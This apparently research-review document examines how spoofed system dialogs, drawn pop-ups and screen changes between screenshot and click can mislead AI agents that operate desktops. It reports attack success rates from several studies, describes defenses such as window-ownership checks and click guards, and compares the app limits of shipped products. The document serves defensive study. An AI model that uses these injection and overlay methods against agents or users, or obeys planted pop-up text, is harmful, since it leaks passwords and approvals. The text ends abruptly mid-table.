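Qubes OS's *QSB 105* (2024) reported that, in the KDE desktop, windows from a helper machine that emulates a display for some qubes lacked the frame and name. An attacker would first have needed a separate flaw to take over the helper.

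All of these flaws affected what the user saw. A harness in dom0 could look up which daemon created the window, and this would probably still have identified the right qube, because each qube has its own daemon. However, running an agent in dom0 would be a bad idea, because it would give a deceived model access to the most privileged part of the system.

A harness inside a qube is safer, and it can capture only that qube's windows. Dom0 adds the frames later, so they should be missing from the harness's screenshots. If a screenshot shows a window with a Qubes frame, a program in the qube has drawn the frame.

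### Passwords typed into a web page

Bravo-Lillo and colleagues measured what people do without such labels. In January and February 2012, they recruited 504 adults in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, and asked them to review three online games. The first two games were on real gaming sites. The researchers secretly ran the third site and claimed there that it needed extra software. After a few seconds, the site displayed a copy of an operating-system password dialog, drawn in the web page.

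Windows users saw either a fake UAC prompt to install Microsoft's Silverlight or a copy of the Windows credential dialog. Mac users saw the macOS password dialog, supposedly for installing Apple's QuickTime. One version of the UAC attack included an instruction to verify that the publisher was Microsoft, and the fake prompt listed Microsoft as the publisher.

The researchers couldn't legally test the passwords, so they surveyed participants about whether the passwords were real. Their site recorded only the number of characters each person typed, and the survey question included this number. The researchers then asked anyone who answered "no" to let them see the text, which gave people who had typed a real password a reason to admit it.

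Altogether 142 people typed something and 95, about 19% of all participants, admitted that it was their real password. Another nine denied it but refused to show the text, so the true number could be slightly higher. The rates differed by dialog:

| Copied dialog | Participants | Admitted typing the real password |
|---|---|---|
| Windows UAC prompt | 192 | 57 (30%) |
| Windows credential dialog | 93 | 17 (18%) |
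| Mac password dialog after a fake installation notice | 101 | 8 (8%) |
| Mac password dialog alone | 92 | 4 (4%) |

The other 26 participants saw the credential dialog without a prior request to maximize their browser, and they did no better at resisting it.

A genuine UAC prompt appears over a dimmed desktop. The copies did not dim the screen but still had the highest rate of the four dialogs in the table. After correcting for the number of comparisons, the researchers found that the difference between the two kinds of Windows dialog could be due to chance. They also warn against concluding that Mac users are more careful, because they put more work into the Windows copies and asked the two groups to install different software.

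In July 2012 they repeated one of the UAC attacks with 199 new participants. Of these, 41 (21%) admitted typing their real password, compared with 27% for the same attack in the first experiment. The 95% confidence interval for the repeat is about 15% to 26%.

These rates may not match those of a real attack. Participants may have trusted a site that a university survey sent them to, and a few suspected that the dialog was part of the study. The researchers cite data from real fake-antivirus campaigns, in which 7.7% of people who saw a fake virus scan started the download and about 5% of the computers completed the installation. But the copied dialogs contained mistakes that a determined attacker could fix. They also imitated Windows Vista, Windows 7 and Mac OS X, so the percentages are a poor guide to today's systems.

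### What gave the copies away

Many people who kept their password to themselves had not recognized the dialog as fake. In the repeat experiment, 63 of the 199 said they thought the window was trying to steal their password. Another 95 neither admitted typing it nor reported that suspicion. Among everyone who held back, whether or not they suspected theft, the most common reason was concern that the software could damage the computer, which 104 people gave. That is a worry about the installation and not about the window that asked for the password. (For the first experiment, the paper gives the share of those holding back who suspected theft as 35.3% in its introduction and 48% in its results.)

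A more careful attacker could remove some of the clues that people noticed, such as the empty username box, the off-center Mac dialog, and the missing Cancel button in some versions. Removing or disabling that button made no statistically significant difference to the number of stolen passwords, which may be relevant to the Mac malware whose dialogs also lack one.

Other participants knew that their own UAC settings didn't require a password to approve an installation, so they concluded that a prompt asking for one was wrong. A harness can make the same check by reading those settings.

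One participant using a Mac came close to checking window ownership by hand. They opened Exposé, a macOS view that spreads out all open windows, and saw that the password dialog existed only inside the browser. A more realistic fake dialog would not have defeated this check, because it doesn't depend on the dialog's appearance. The Qubes documentation recommends similar views for detecting an imitation desktop.

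The experiment shows that many people will type a password when the usual signs of a system dialog are missing. It didn't include a group that saw a reliable origin label, so it can't show how much one would help.

### Secret pictures and key combinations

Bravo-Lillo and colleagues also review other ways to show people that a dialog is genuine. In one, the user chooses a picture that only the trusted program can display and learns to expect it next to every password request. An online banking system used this idea, and Schechter and others attacked it by telling users that the picture was unavailable because of maintenance.

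That excuse would not work on a harness, which can refuse every request that lacks the picture. But the picture would appear in the harness's screenshots, and any other program able to capture that part of the screen could copy it. The picture would be weaker evidence than the owner's verified signature.

Another method requires the user to press a key combination that applications can't intercept, such as Ctrl+Alt+Del on Windows, before entering a password. Libonati and others tested mechanisms of this kind for website logins in a field study. None came close to being foolproof, even though participants knew the researchers were testing them and had an incentive to protect their passwords.

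Bravo-Lillo and colleagues suggest making the picture appear when the user presses the key combination. They also argue that operating systems should forbid programs from collecting the computer's password in windows that are easy to imitate, because legitimate programs that do this teach people to type it there.

A harness's policy can weaken in a way that resembles habit formation in people. If a company's own installer asks for the computer's password in an ordinary window, somebody will want an exception so that the agent can finish the task. An attacker can then try to get the password through any program on the exception list.

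### What carries over to a harness

People overlook missing cues, get used to prompts, and judge a dialog by its appearance. A harness that queries the window system before each action avoids these mistakes. It can also stop if the query returns nothing, whereas many participants carried on when the dimmed background was missing.

Checking every time only helps if the harness knows which origin to expect. Password managers solve a version of this problem on the web by storing each password with the website it belongs to and filling it in only when the browser is at that site. Infantino, Ali and colleagues (2026) write in *Vault Raider*, a paper on attacks against password managers on the desktop, that autofill in a browser can "trivially thwart phishing" because the site's domain is readily available. A page that looks exactly like the bank's gets no password if its domain is wrong.

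A harness can treat the computer's password in the same way, by releasing it only to the few programs that should receive it. But a dialog with only "Allow" and "Cancel" has no stored secret to match against an origin. The harness needs another source of information about what the dialog is supposed to be, and if the model gets that information from the screenshot, the check again depends on the dialog's appearance.

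## Experiments on agents that operate a screen

People often overlook signs that a dialog is fake, and models that read screenshots may do better or worse. Researchers have tested these models mainly with pop-ups that appear while an agent is working on something else. Most of these pop-ups have no window of their own, so those experiments measure how a model reacts when it can judge a pop-up only by its appearance.

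### Pop-ups drawn into the screenshot

In *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups*, Zhang, Yu and Yang (2025) tested five models from 2024. They drew pop-ups into the agents' screenshots during tasks on websites and in OSWorld, a set of test tasks for an Ubuntu desktop. Each pop-up had a headline that summarized the user's task, an instruction such as "Please click (x, y)" and a banner reading "OK". On average, the agents clicked a pop-up in 86% of the steps where one appeared, and their task success fell by 47%. Among agents that worked from plain screenshots of the desktop, the click rate ranged from 80% for Gemini 1.5 to 100% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

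These pop-ups looked suspicious by design, and the researchers expected an experienced person to ignore them. But they also assumed an attacker who knew the user's task and the pop-up's exact position. Without that knowledge the attack was weaker, as these results for GPT-4 Turbo with plain screenshots show:

| Pop-up | Steps in which the agent clicked it |
|---|---|
| Headline from the user's task, with coordinates | 93.3% |
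| Headline "VIRUS DETECTED" | 90.0% |
| Headline guessed from the screen | 53.9% |
| "Please click here" instead of coordinates | 11.3% |
| No text | 2.4% |

Of these, the virus warning is closest to a fake system message. The agent tended to click it before continuing the task, as if the warning were a problem to clear up.

Telling the model to ignore pop-ups didn't help. A longer warning, which also told it to ignore clicking instructions, reduced the rate to 52.0%. Repeating a warning at every step reduced it to 5.9% of steps, but the agent still clicked at least once in 32% of tasks. When the researchers removed the words "Please click" from the pop-up, that rose to 44% of tasks. The per-task figure matters more for passwords, because the agent only has to type a password once for the attacker to have it.

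An ownership check would not have helped in these experiments. The pop-ups existed only in the screenshot, so a harness would have found the real program underneath and approved the click. *AgentHijack* (2026), a benchmark of common on-screen disturbances, also draws its pop-ups into the screenshot.

### Pop-up results from 2026

The nearest desktop result on newer models comes from *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026). Its benchmark includes 50 tasks in which a pop-up shows misleading text that a model wrote to suit the task. An attack counted as successful if the agent chose to trust the pop-up in any of three runs. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did so in 94% of the tasks and Claude 4.5 Opus in 44%. Rates for the open-source agents ranged from 92% to 100%.

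Opus did better because it considered where the pop-up came from. In one case it reasoned that "this is NOT a legitimate Chrome dialog" and dismissed the pop-up, while Sonnet treated such pop-ups as genuine system dialogs. But Opus judged the origin from the image of the screen, so a more careful imitation might fool it.

In the same study, when the Claude models refused any of the 250 tasks without pop-ups, they almost always did so at the first step. System dialogs often appear later, when the agent is already working on the task, which is a reason not to rely on the model to stay alert.

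Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, used more ordinary pop-ups inside web pages, such as "Your session has expired", "Verify you are human" and "Allow notifications?". The text is harmless, and the button's malicious destination appears only in the page's code. The attack succeeded if the agent downloaded a file, typed into a fake sign-in page or granted a permission. It succeeded in 92.0% of 540 runs against an agent that used Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open-weight model, and worked from screenshots alone.

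The researchers then tested ten defenses and let an attacking model rewrite each pop-up as many as ten times, using feedback from the defense. The attacks succeeded 91.87% of the time on average. Without further changes, the rewritten pages also succeeded 92.2% of the time against Gemma-4-12B and 83.9% against Muse-Glimmer-30B, two other open-weight models. All three models are small, so the results don't show how GPT-6 Astra or the strongest Claude models would respond. No published pop-up test of those models seems to exist.

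Window ownership would help little here, because the browser owns both the fake "Allow notifications?" box and the real one. A harness would have to check whether the browser has a permission request open, or read the button's destination before clicking.

After Zhang, Zhong and colleagues trained a detector on their own attack pages, no attack succeeded against the screenshot-only agent. But the detector also flagged 38.9% of harmless versions of the same pop-ups, up from 1.1% before training. False alarms are a serious problem for any check that judges by appearance, because real notices look like the fakes.

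Attacks on 2026 agents don't need pop-ups. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) hid instructions in emails, tools, documents and images across 14 areas of work. The attacks succeeded more than 25% of the time against Claude Code, the most resistant agent they tested. Agents built with OpenAI's and Google's toolkits often carried out a harmful action and refused afterwards. Refusing doesn't help once the password has been sent, so a harness has to check before it types.

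### Between the screenshot and the click

In these pop-up tests, the bait was visible to the model. An attacker can also wait until the harness takes the screenshot, then change the screen while the model is processing the image.

Xu measured the delay between screenshot and action while Claude Opus 4.6 carried out ten OSWorld tasks on an Ubuntu virtual machine. The delay averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23 seconds. The study is a single-author preprint with a small sample, but most of the delay is the time the model takes to answer, so any agent that waits for a model's answer between screenshot and action will have some delay.

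The attacker in these tests was a program with an ordinary user's rights. One second after the screenshot, it did one of three things:

- **Overlay.** It opened a new window, which was a small banner in the corner, a warning dialog in the middle, or a window that filled the screen.
- **Window swap.** It had prepared a small window where a web shop's "Place Order" button would be and kept it hidden. It now raised this window above the browser, with a label such as "Confirm Transfer $9,999 → ATK-ACC".
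- **Page change.** It switched on the invisible layer inside the checkout page, which sent the order form to the attacker.

With no defense, the attacks redirected the agent's click this often, in 45 trials for each result:

| Attack | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4o | Qwen3.6-plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-screen overlay | 66.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Window swap | 100% | 57.8% | 0% |
| Page change | 100% | 91.1% | 100% |

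Qwen scored zero because its clicks landed 5 to 20 pixels below the attacker's window, so the result isn't evidence of caution. Many of GPT-4o's clicks missed for the same reason. Xu argues that an attacker who knew where a model tends to click could move the window there. A larger window should also work, though the experiment tested neither.

Claude didn't click the corner banner or the warning dialog. The warning, made with zenity, the Linux tool that can also show a fake password dialog, was the closest thing in the study to a spoofed system dialog. In most of those trials the agent reported that it couldn't continue. That is hard to reconcile with the timing, because a model that had seen only the unobstructed screen would have had no reason to stop. Xu's summary also lists the overlays as visible when the screenshot was taken. Claude may therefore have seen the attack in the overlay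 trials, which makes them weaker evidence about timing than the other two.

The window swap failed completely against GNOME's dock, the bar of application icons. GNOME's compositor draws the dock above ordinary X11 windows, so the attacker's window couldn't cover an icon. The same should hold for GNOME's administrator password prompt, though the dock result came only from a pilot test.

### A second look before the click

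Xu's defense wraps the function that performs the click. It takes a fresh screenshot just before clicking and applies three layers:

1. The pixel layer compares a square of 160 by 160 pixels around the click point in the old and new screenshots. It uses a standard measure of similarity that gives 1 for identical images, and stops the click if the score is below 0.92.
2. The screen layer counts changed pixels everywhere else and stops the click if they exceed 0.2% of the screen.
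3. The window-list layer gets a list of windows from `wmctrl`, an X11 command-line tool, at both times. It stops the click if a new window's title contains "security", "alert", "warning", "zenity" or "systemoverlay".

These are the layers credited with stopping each attack on Claude:

| Attack | Trials | Pixel layer | Screen layer | Window-list layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlays, all three kinds | 135 | 30 | 105 | Not needed |
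| Window swap | 45 | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| Page change | 45 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

An unrelated browser animation triggered the only detection of a page change. The invisible layer changes no pixels, so both screenshots look the same. It also isn't a window, so it doesn't appear in any window list. Xu proposes adding a fourth layer that compares the structure of the web page.

The whole check takes less than a tenth of a second. It raised no false alarms in 30 trials without an attacker, but with so few trials the true rate could still be nearly 10% per action. The screen layer looks too sensitive for a busy desktop. On a 1920 by 1080 screen, 0.2% is about 4,100 pixels, or a square 64 pixels wide, and a playing video or a harmless notification would change more than that.

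Some of the preprint's numbers also conflict. Xu claims a margin of at least 0.28 between the pixel threshold and the attacks, but scores for the window swap reached 0.89, only 0.03 below the threshold. Xu also reports 44 successes in 45 trials as 99.3%, but the correct figure is 97.8%. The pixel layer probably catches a red window that appears over a web page, but someone else should test the thresholds before a harness relies on them.

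### Why the window list missed every swap

According to Xu, the window-list layer scored zero because the attacker's window was already on the list, hidden, when the harness took the first screenshot, so it did not count as new when it became visible.

This explanation is doubtful because `wmctrl` reads the window manager's list, which contains only the windows it is managing. The attack hid its window by "withdrawing" it, which under the usual X11 conventions makes the window manager stop managing it. The window should therefore have dropped off the list and come back as a new entry. The explanation would fit the X server's own tree of windows, which includes hidden ones.

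Three other explanations fit the published description better:

- **The title didn't match.** The layer ignores a new window unless its title contains one of the five words. Xu doesn't give the window's title, and the label quoted from it contains none of them.
- **The window was never on the list.** Borderless windows made with Tkinter, the toolkit used in the attack, normally bypass the window manager. The corner banner was one of these, and the layer missed it too. Xu attributes that miss to the compositor having drawn the banner, which contradicts the earlier description of it as a Tkinter window.
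- **The layer never ran.** The wrapper applies the layers in order and stops at the first alarm. The pixel layer raised one in all 45 trials, so the wrapper as described would not have reached the window list.

Relying on the window title alone makes this layer unsafe, because attackers choose their own windows' titles. The layer allows a malicious window titled "Downloads" but stops the agent when a harmless program opens one titled "Security settings".

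The screen layer never reads the window's owner. If the harness had looked up the topmost window at the click point just before clicking, it would have found a Python program instead of Chromium. That lookup doesn't depend on the window's color or title, or on whether the window is new. It also ignores notifications elsewhere on the screen, while the screen layer would treat them as attacks. The harness would have to get the PID from the X server, not from _NET_WM_PID.

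An ownership lookup would still miss the page change and, on X11, false text painted into a genuine window. The pixel layer can catch that text if it appears after the first screenshot, so the two checks work better together.

Neither check removes the delay completely. All of these attacks waited a fixed second without reacting to the harness. On X11, a program can follow the pointer and raise its window when the pointer reaches the button. The harness can make this harder by moving the pointer first, looking up the owner, then clicking immediately.

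An ordinary program on GNOME under Wayland can't get the window list, and `wmctrl` finds only windows that use X11. Xu is therefore too optimistic about the window list in stating that any real deployment can supply the information these layers need, including on Wayland.

The preprint also announces a benchmark of 50 scenarios, some of which alter administrator password prompts. The reported trials use file, terminal and web-form tasks, so they don't show whether an agent would type a password into a swapped window.

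### A guard that examines the button

*Visual Confused Deputy* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem as an agent approving one action while carrying out another. The name comes from "confused deputy", an old computer security term for a program that someone tricks into misusing its authority. The paper lists three causes: the model clicks in the wrong place, someone has doctored the screenshot, or the screen changes before the click.

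In a demonstration on a simulated security dashboard, eight lines of code in a compromised harness swapped the images of two buttons, "Acknowledge Alert" and "Admin: Reset Credentials", in the screenshot before the model saw it. The model clicked what looked like "Acknowledge Alert" and opened the dialog for resetting credentials. Looking up the window's owner would not have helped, because both buttons belong to the same dashboard.

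Their defense is a guard that runs outside the agent. For each click it does the following:

1. It cuts out the part of the screenshot around the click point and compares it with stored pictures of allowed and forbidden buttons.
2. It compares the model's stated reasoning with stored examples of allowed and forbidden intentions.
3. It blocks the click if either comparison comes closer to the forbidden examples.

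The guard takes about 14 milliseconds per click. On 260 screenshots from professional programs, the best combination of the picture comparison and the comparison of the model's reasoning caught 87.4% of clicks on the wrong element and allowed 88.8% of correct ones. The picture comparison caught no dangerous clicks when the button was an ordinary gray "Send" or "Confirm". In 20 scenarios of that kind, the comparison of the model's reasoning caught every dangerous click.

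A good copy of a system dialog would defeat both comparisons. Its "OK" button looks the same as the genuine one, and the model's reasoning is also the same because it treats the click as part of an installation. The guard would have to allow both clicks or block both. The researchers found a similar limit when their guard blocked a legitimate "Send", and concluded that the click alone isn't enough to distinguish it from a harmful one. The window's owner could distinguish the two dialogs, but the guard doesn't use it.

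The guard also needs its own copy of the real screen to catch a doctored screenshot, because a picture supplied by the compromised harness would show the harmless button. Liu and colleagues don't claim that the guard covers a screen that changes between screenshot and click, although they name this as a cause.

### Plans made before the agent sees the screen

Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) separate planning from reading the screen. One model writes a complete plan from the user's request without ever seeing a screenshot, and includes branches for the situations it expects. A second model reads the screen only to answer questions in the plan, such as whether a cookie banner is visible. Ordinary software then follows the matching branch, so text on the screen can't add a step to the plan. The design kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld tasks.

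An attacker can still influence which branch the software takes, which the researchers call Branch Steering. Many plans for browser tasks include a step that closes cookie pop-ups. When the researchers put a fake cookie pop-up inside an advertisement, the agent clicked it and went to the attacker's site, following only steps that the planner had written.

They tried two checks on what the screen-reading model reported, and their attacks got past both:

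- **The page's own code.** This exposed the fake in simple advertisements, because the code labeled the frame "Advertisement". In a more flexible type of advertisement, the attacker could replace that frame with one labeled as a cookie notice.
- **A second model.** It had trouble telling fake cookie pop-ups from real ones without also blocking harmless tasks. Small changes to an advertisement's pixels also made the screen-reading model give false coordinates with a plausible explanation, and the second model accepted them.

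All of these attacks took place in a browser, but the same weakness would affect system dialogs. A plan for installing software might include the branch "if the system asks for a password, enter it", which a spoofed dialog would trigger. The check against the page's code failed because the attacker could write that code. A plan could instead require the harness to confirm the dialog's owner with the operating system before taking the password branch, and an attacker can't fake that answer by drawing on the screen. This check still wouldn't stop an attacker whose code runs inside a trusted program.

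### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment seems to have given an agent the verified owner of each window and measured whether it resisted spoofed dialogs. The closest results are Claude 4.5 Opus judging a dialog's origin from its appearance and Xu's list of titles, neither of which uses window ownership.

Such a test would need real windows from separate programs, since a pop-up drawn into a screenshot has no owner. It would have to include genuine dialogs as well as fakes, to show how often the protection stops legitimate work. It could then compare four arrangements:

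| What the agent gets | What the comparison would show |
|---|---|
| The screenshot only | The baseline |
| The screenshot and the window's self-declared name | Whether a false name makes the agent more trusting |
| The screenshot and the owner's verified identity | Whether the model uses reliable information |
| A harness that refuses to type when the owner is wrong | How much protection remains when the model has no say |

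The last two could give quite different results. A model that knows the window belongs to osascript might still believe a line in the dialog that says osascript is handling the request for macOS, while a harness with a fixed list wouldn't read that line.

The test should also include genuine dialogs that an attacker triggers, where checking the window's owner should make no difference. It should measure how many tasks end with the attacker holding a password or an approval, because a low rate of clicks per step can still result in a high rate of failed tasks.

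## How shipped desktop agents use application identity

Shipped products use application identity mainly to limit where an agent may act. Anthropic and OpenAI ask the user which apps the agent may operate, and the open-source Cua Driver ties its actions to a particular window. These limits can keep an agent from answering a fake dialog that belongs to the wrong program, but they don't establish whether a dialog is genuine. Microsoft gives the agent its own account and desktop.

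### Claude's approvals and control levels

Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI* describes how Claude's command-line version on macOS asks for permission to use apps. The first time Claude needs an app in a session, the user gets a prompt listing the app, any extra permissions such as clipboard access, and the number of other apps the harness will hide. Approval lasts for the session, or 30 minutes when the task came through Dispatch, which lets users send Claude work from a phone. Terminals, Finder and System Settings carry an extra warning, but the user can still approve them.

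Claude's level of control also depends on the type of app, and users can't change these levels. The first two columns come from Anthropic's *Desktop application*, and the third follows from them.

| Type of app | What Claude can do | Effect on an impostor |
|---|---|---|
| Browsers, trading platforms | See the app in screenshots | A web page's fake system dialog gets no clicks or typing |
| Terminals, code editors | Click and scroll, but not type or use keyboard shortcuts | Claude can't type a ClickFix command there |
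| Everything else | Click, type, drag and use shortcuts | Claude can answer any dialog the app shows |

The browser limit comes closest to defending against spoofed dialogs, because a fake dialog drawn by a web page belongs to the browser. Anthropic's stated reason for the limit, however, is to steer Claude toward its dedicated browser tools. Those tools can click and type in web pages, so Claude could still answer a fake dialog through them.

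The terminal limit has a similar gap. On Windows the Run box belongs to Explorer, and File Explorer isn't among the apps with reduced control. A user who approves File Explorer may therefore also let Claude type commands into the Run box. Anthropic doesn't say whether Claude treats the Run box and File Explorer separately. Claude also has its own tool for running shell commands, with separate permissions.

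### Windows the user has not approved

When Claude starts controlling the screen, the harness hides the other visible apps and restores them when Claude finishes. The terminal running Claude stays visible to the user, but the harness leaves it out of screenshots so that Claude doesn't mistake its own output, or the approval prompts that appear there, for part of the task.

A hidden app can't cover an approved one, so hiding should remove many overlays. But Anthropic says apps are hidden when Claude starts work, and doesn't say what happens if another program opens a window later. In Xu's tests, the attacker changed the screen one second after the screenshot. A check before every click would deal with that. Anthropic says Claude can control only approved apps, but doesn't say when the harness checks.

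On macOS 15 or later, Claude in the desktop app works in background windows by default while the user does something else, according to Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*. An overlay could intercept a click sent to a position on the screen, but not one sent directly to the approved app. Anthropic doesn't explain which method the harness uses in this mode.

Some actions reach unapproved apps. If Claude clicks a link in an approved email app, the link may open in Chrome. Anthropic says it can prevent Claude from seeing the Chrome window but can't stop the link from opening. Claude may also indirectly affect an app the user has put on a deny list, through an app it is allowed to use.

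Anthropic doesn't say what happens when macOS asks for an administrator's password. SecurityAgent owns that dialog, and a user wouldn't normally approve SecurityAgent as an app, so strictly limiting Claude to approved apps would keep it out of that dialog and the osascript dialog that Atomic Stealer shows. But it's unclear whether system processes count as apps under the rule, or whether approving an app also covers the helper processes that some apps use to show dialogs. Anthropic trains Claude to avoid entering sensitive data, but warns users not to rely on that training instead of blocking sensitive apps.

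### Codex and administrator prompts

According to OpenAI's *Computer Use*, as of May 2026, Codex, the company's coding agent, can act only in the apps a user allows. It can't authenticate as an administrator or approve security and privacy prompts. It also can't operate terminal apps or itself, because either could let it bypass its security policies.

Codex leaves prompts for administrator rights to the user, whatever caused them. This helps when malware triggers a genuine prompt, because an ownership check can't distinguish it from one with a legitimate cause.

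A rule against answering genuine prompts doesn't necessarily stop an agent from answering fake ones. If Codex recognizes an administrator prompt because SecurityAgent owns it, the rule wouldn't apply to a copy shown by osascript, so the list of allowed apps would have to block it. The two rules together would still miss a fake inside an allowed app, such as a web page in an allowed browser, or an AppleScript dialog that malware has told Finder to show when Finder is allowed. If Codex recognizes prompts by their appearance, it would also refuse to answer good copies, but might answer a poor one. OpenAI doesn't say which method it uses.

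OpenAI advises users to cancel the task if Codex "starts interacting with the wrong window", so users are still expected to catch some mistakes. This is difficult when Codex works in the background. The Mac version could operate several apps at once without bringing them to the front, according to MacStories' April 2026 article *OpenAI’s New Codex App Has the Best ‘Computer Use’ Feature*.

Codex has one way to get past a system password screen without typing into it. If the user turns on "locked use", Codex installs an authorization plug-in, a component that Apple lets developers add to the macOS unlock process. Codex can then unlock the Mac for a task as follows:

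1. The user starts a task from another device while the Mac is locked.
2. Codex checks that the unlock attempt belongs to an active, trusted computer-use turn.
3. It unlocks the Mac temporarily and covers every display.
4. If somebody touches the keyboard or pointer, it locks the Mac again and stops unlocking it automatically until the user unlocks it by hand.

OpenAI says other apps and local processes can't use this route to unlock the computer. Because a plug-in helps unlock the computer, the model shouldn't need to read a lock screen or type a password. A fake lock screen like SynkLoader's would therefore get no password from the model. OpenAI offers no equivalent for administrator prompts.

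### What changed when Codex joined ChatGPT

Codex gained computer use on Windows in May 2026. The Tech Outlook's *OpenAI rolls out Windows support for Codex’s Computer Use* (2026) reports that it runs on the user's active desktop and can't work in the background while the user continues in the same session. Windows shows administrator prompts on a separate secure desktop by default, so Codex should not be able to reach them, whether or not OpenAI's own rule applies.

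In July, OpenAI merged the Codex app with the ChatGPT desktop app. The newer guide, *Using your computer and browser*, explains how to choose which apps ChatGPT may use and how to remove an app from the always-allowed list. It doesn't mention the refusals for terminals, administrator prompts or privacy prompts. OpenAI may have kept these refusals and left them out of the shorter guide, but anyone who relies on them should test the current version.

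TechFinitive's *Should you hand control of your computer to ChatGPT Work?* also describes a setting that lets ChatGPT use any app. The journalist left the app's other permissions at their defaults, under which it should still ask before critical actions. But with this setting on, the app list no longer blocks a lookalike from an unknown program.

### How the products recognize an app

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI explains how its product decides which app a window belongs to, or how it recognizes an approved app the next time it runs. The products may check code signatures, or they may rely on names or bundle identifiers, which a malicious app can copy.

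DeepChat, a desktop chat app that builds on Cua Driver, instructs its model to compare the user's request with each app's name and bundle identifier, and to "treat bundle_id as the strongest identity signal", according to a copy of the instructions on SkillsMP. This makes sense for working out which app a person means, especially when the name is translated or abbreviated, but it would be a poor basis for storing an approval.

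If a harness stored an approval for Signal under Signal's bundle identifier, the approval would also cover Mysk's replacement. Claude's approvals end with the session, which limits how long the mistake lasts. Codex's "Always allow" option carries an approval into later tasks, so it could still cover the replacement weeks later. A harness could prevent this by storing the developer's team identifier with the approval and checking the running process against it.

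Outside researchers could test how the products identify apps. They could approve an app, quit it, start an ad hoc-signed app with the same name and identifier, and see whether the agent asks for approval again. No such test seems to have been published.

### Cua Driver

Cua Driver, published by Cua, lets agents operate native apps on macOS, Windows and Linux. Tessl's *cua-driver* reproduces the instructions that the project's repository gives to agents. The agent reads one window, identified by its PID and window ID, and gets a token for each button or field, which it passes back when it clicks. For example, `s0000002a:11` means row 11 of a particular read. A new read of the window in the same session replaces the old tokens.

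On Linux, when an agent clicks with a token, the driver invokes the control's accessibility action instead of using the pointer. The application carries out the action internally, as Cua's *Linux and Wayland* explains, so a window placed on top doesn't receive the click. In Xu's window swap, the action should have gone to the shop's real "Place Order" button, even though the attacker's window covered it.

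Sometimes the model has only pixels to work from. On Wayland, Cua Driver converts a pixel into a control:

1. A small extension inside GNOME Shell supplies the window's position. The driver needs it because GTK 4, a common toolkit for Linux apps, reports every control as being at the screen's top-left corner.
2. The driver adds each control's position within the window to the window's position on the screen.
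3. It looks for controls whose area contains the pixel.
4. It picks the smallest one that can act, because a button usually contains a text label that does nothing when clicked.
5. It triggers that control's action.

If the model's screenshot includes an overlay, this method has the same weakness as a harness does with a click-through window on Windows. Capturing only the target window's pixels would avoid this weakness.

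Cua Driver is the only one of the three whose published instructions explain what it does when it can't establish identity. If it can't prove that a control belongs to the chosen window, it returns the error `window_scope_unproven` and sends nothing. Another error, `surface_identity_unproven`, directs the agent to recovery steps for screen capture on Wayland. Some gaps on Wayland exist because GNOME and KDE lack a window list. On those desktops, the driver builds a list from the accessibility bus, gives each window an ID of its own, and then finds controls through the process.

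The driver proves only that a control belongs to a window. An "OK" button in a malicious program's window passes this check. The driver's errors guard against accidentally acting on the wrong target, but a separate policy has to decide whether the intended target is trustworthy.

Native Wayland support is also off unless the user sets an environment variable. When it is off, the driver uses Xwayland for apps that have X11 windows, according to Cua's *Platform support*. That page lists Sway as supported with limits and other wlroots-based compositors as unproven.

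The instructions leave system permission prompts to the user or a trusted host program, except for the two macOS permissions that the driver itself needs, and then only on a computer whose owner has authorized it for that task. They also don't let an application's content authorize an action. A deceived model might not follow these instructions, but the driver enforces the refusal to act on an unproven control, so that refusal doesn't depend on the model.

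| | Claude | Codex (May 2026) | Cua Driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main limit | Apps the user approves, with control levels by type | Apps the user allows | One chosen window, or the whole desktop if authorized |
| Terminals | Click only | Refused | No general ban in the instructions |
| Administrator and privacy prompts | Not stated | Refused | Left to the user, by instruction |
| How it identifies an app | Not stated | Not stated | PID and window ID, with no signature check described |
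| Test for whether a dialog is genuine | None described | None described | None described |

### Microsoft's agent account and separate session

In late 2025, Microsoft announced an experimental Windows feature called agent workspace. An agent runs under its own standard account and works in a separate Windows session with its own desktop. The user can give it access to common folders such as Documents and Downloads.

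In June 2026 Microsoft described isolation at two levels, the process and the session. Isolating a process limits what the program can reach, but its windows can share a desktop with everything else the user runs. Isolating the session changes which programs can put a window in front of the agent. A program can't list, cover, capture or send messages to windows in another session, and a program without administrator rights normally can't open processes that belong to another account.

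Malware running as the user therefore can't carry out most of the attacks described so far. It can't raise a window over the agent's target between the screenshot and the click, show the agent a lookalike dialog, or edit the memory of a harness that runs under the agent's account. The harness doesn't need to recognize these windows and dialogs as fake, because the malware can't put them on its screen.

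Other impostors remain inside the agent's own session:

- **Web pages** can still draw fake dialogs in the agent's browser.
- **Programs the agent starts** run in its session with its rights. Malware in the user's account could replace an installer in a shared Downloads folder and wait for the agent to open it.
- **ClickFix pages** can still persuade the agent to run a command, which brings the attacker into the session.

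Microsoft warned in 2025 that malicious content in documents or interface elements could override an agent's instructions and lead it to leak data or install malware.

A fake password dialog is less useful to an attacker there because the agent doesn't need the user's Windows password or an administrator's, though it may still have website passwords or signed-in accounts. An attacker can also target the user. If the agent stops at a sign-in screen and asks for help, the user may type a password into a window on the agent's desktop without knowing which program drew it.

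It is difficult to isolate an agent without making it useless. When OpenAI built a sandbox for Codex's shell commands on Windows, it found that none of the existing Microsoft tools it considered fully met its requirements. OpenAI described one of them, AppContainer, as being for apps whose exact needs are known in advance. A general-purpose agent's needs depend on the task the user gives it.

Cua provides stronger separation through its Spaces app, which gives an agent a whole desktop in a virtual machine or other separate environment, on the user's computer, another computer or a cloud account. A new desktop has none of the user's signed-in accounts, so Cua added a feature called Teleport, which moves an app such as Chrome or Slack into the Space still signed in. Cua keeps these sessions encrypted and releases them only after the user approves. Once they are inside, malware in the same Space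 may be able to use them, so Teleport makes the Space more useful but weakens its protection. Users can also enter the desktop to make a choice, which exposes them to any fake dialog already on it.

### App approval and separate sessions compared

The four attackers fare differently against the two approaches. The table assumes that each product does what its maker describes.

| Attacker | App approval on the user's desktop | Separate account and session |
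|---|---|---|
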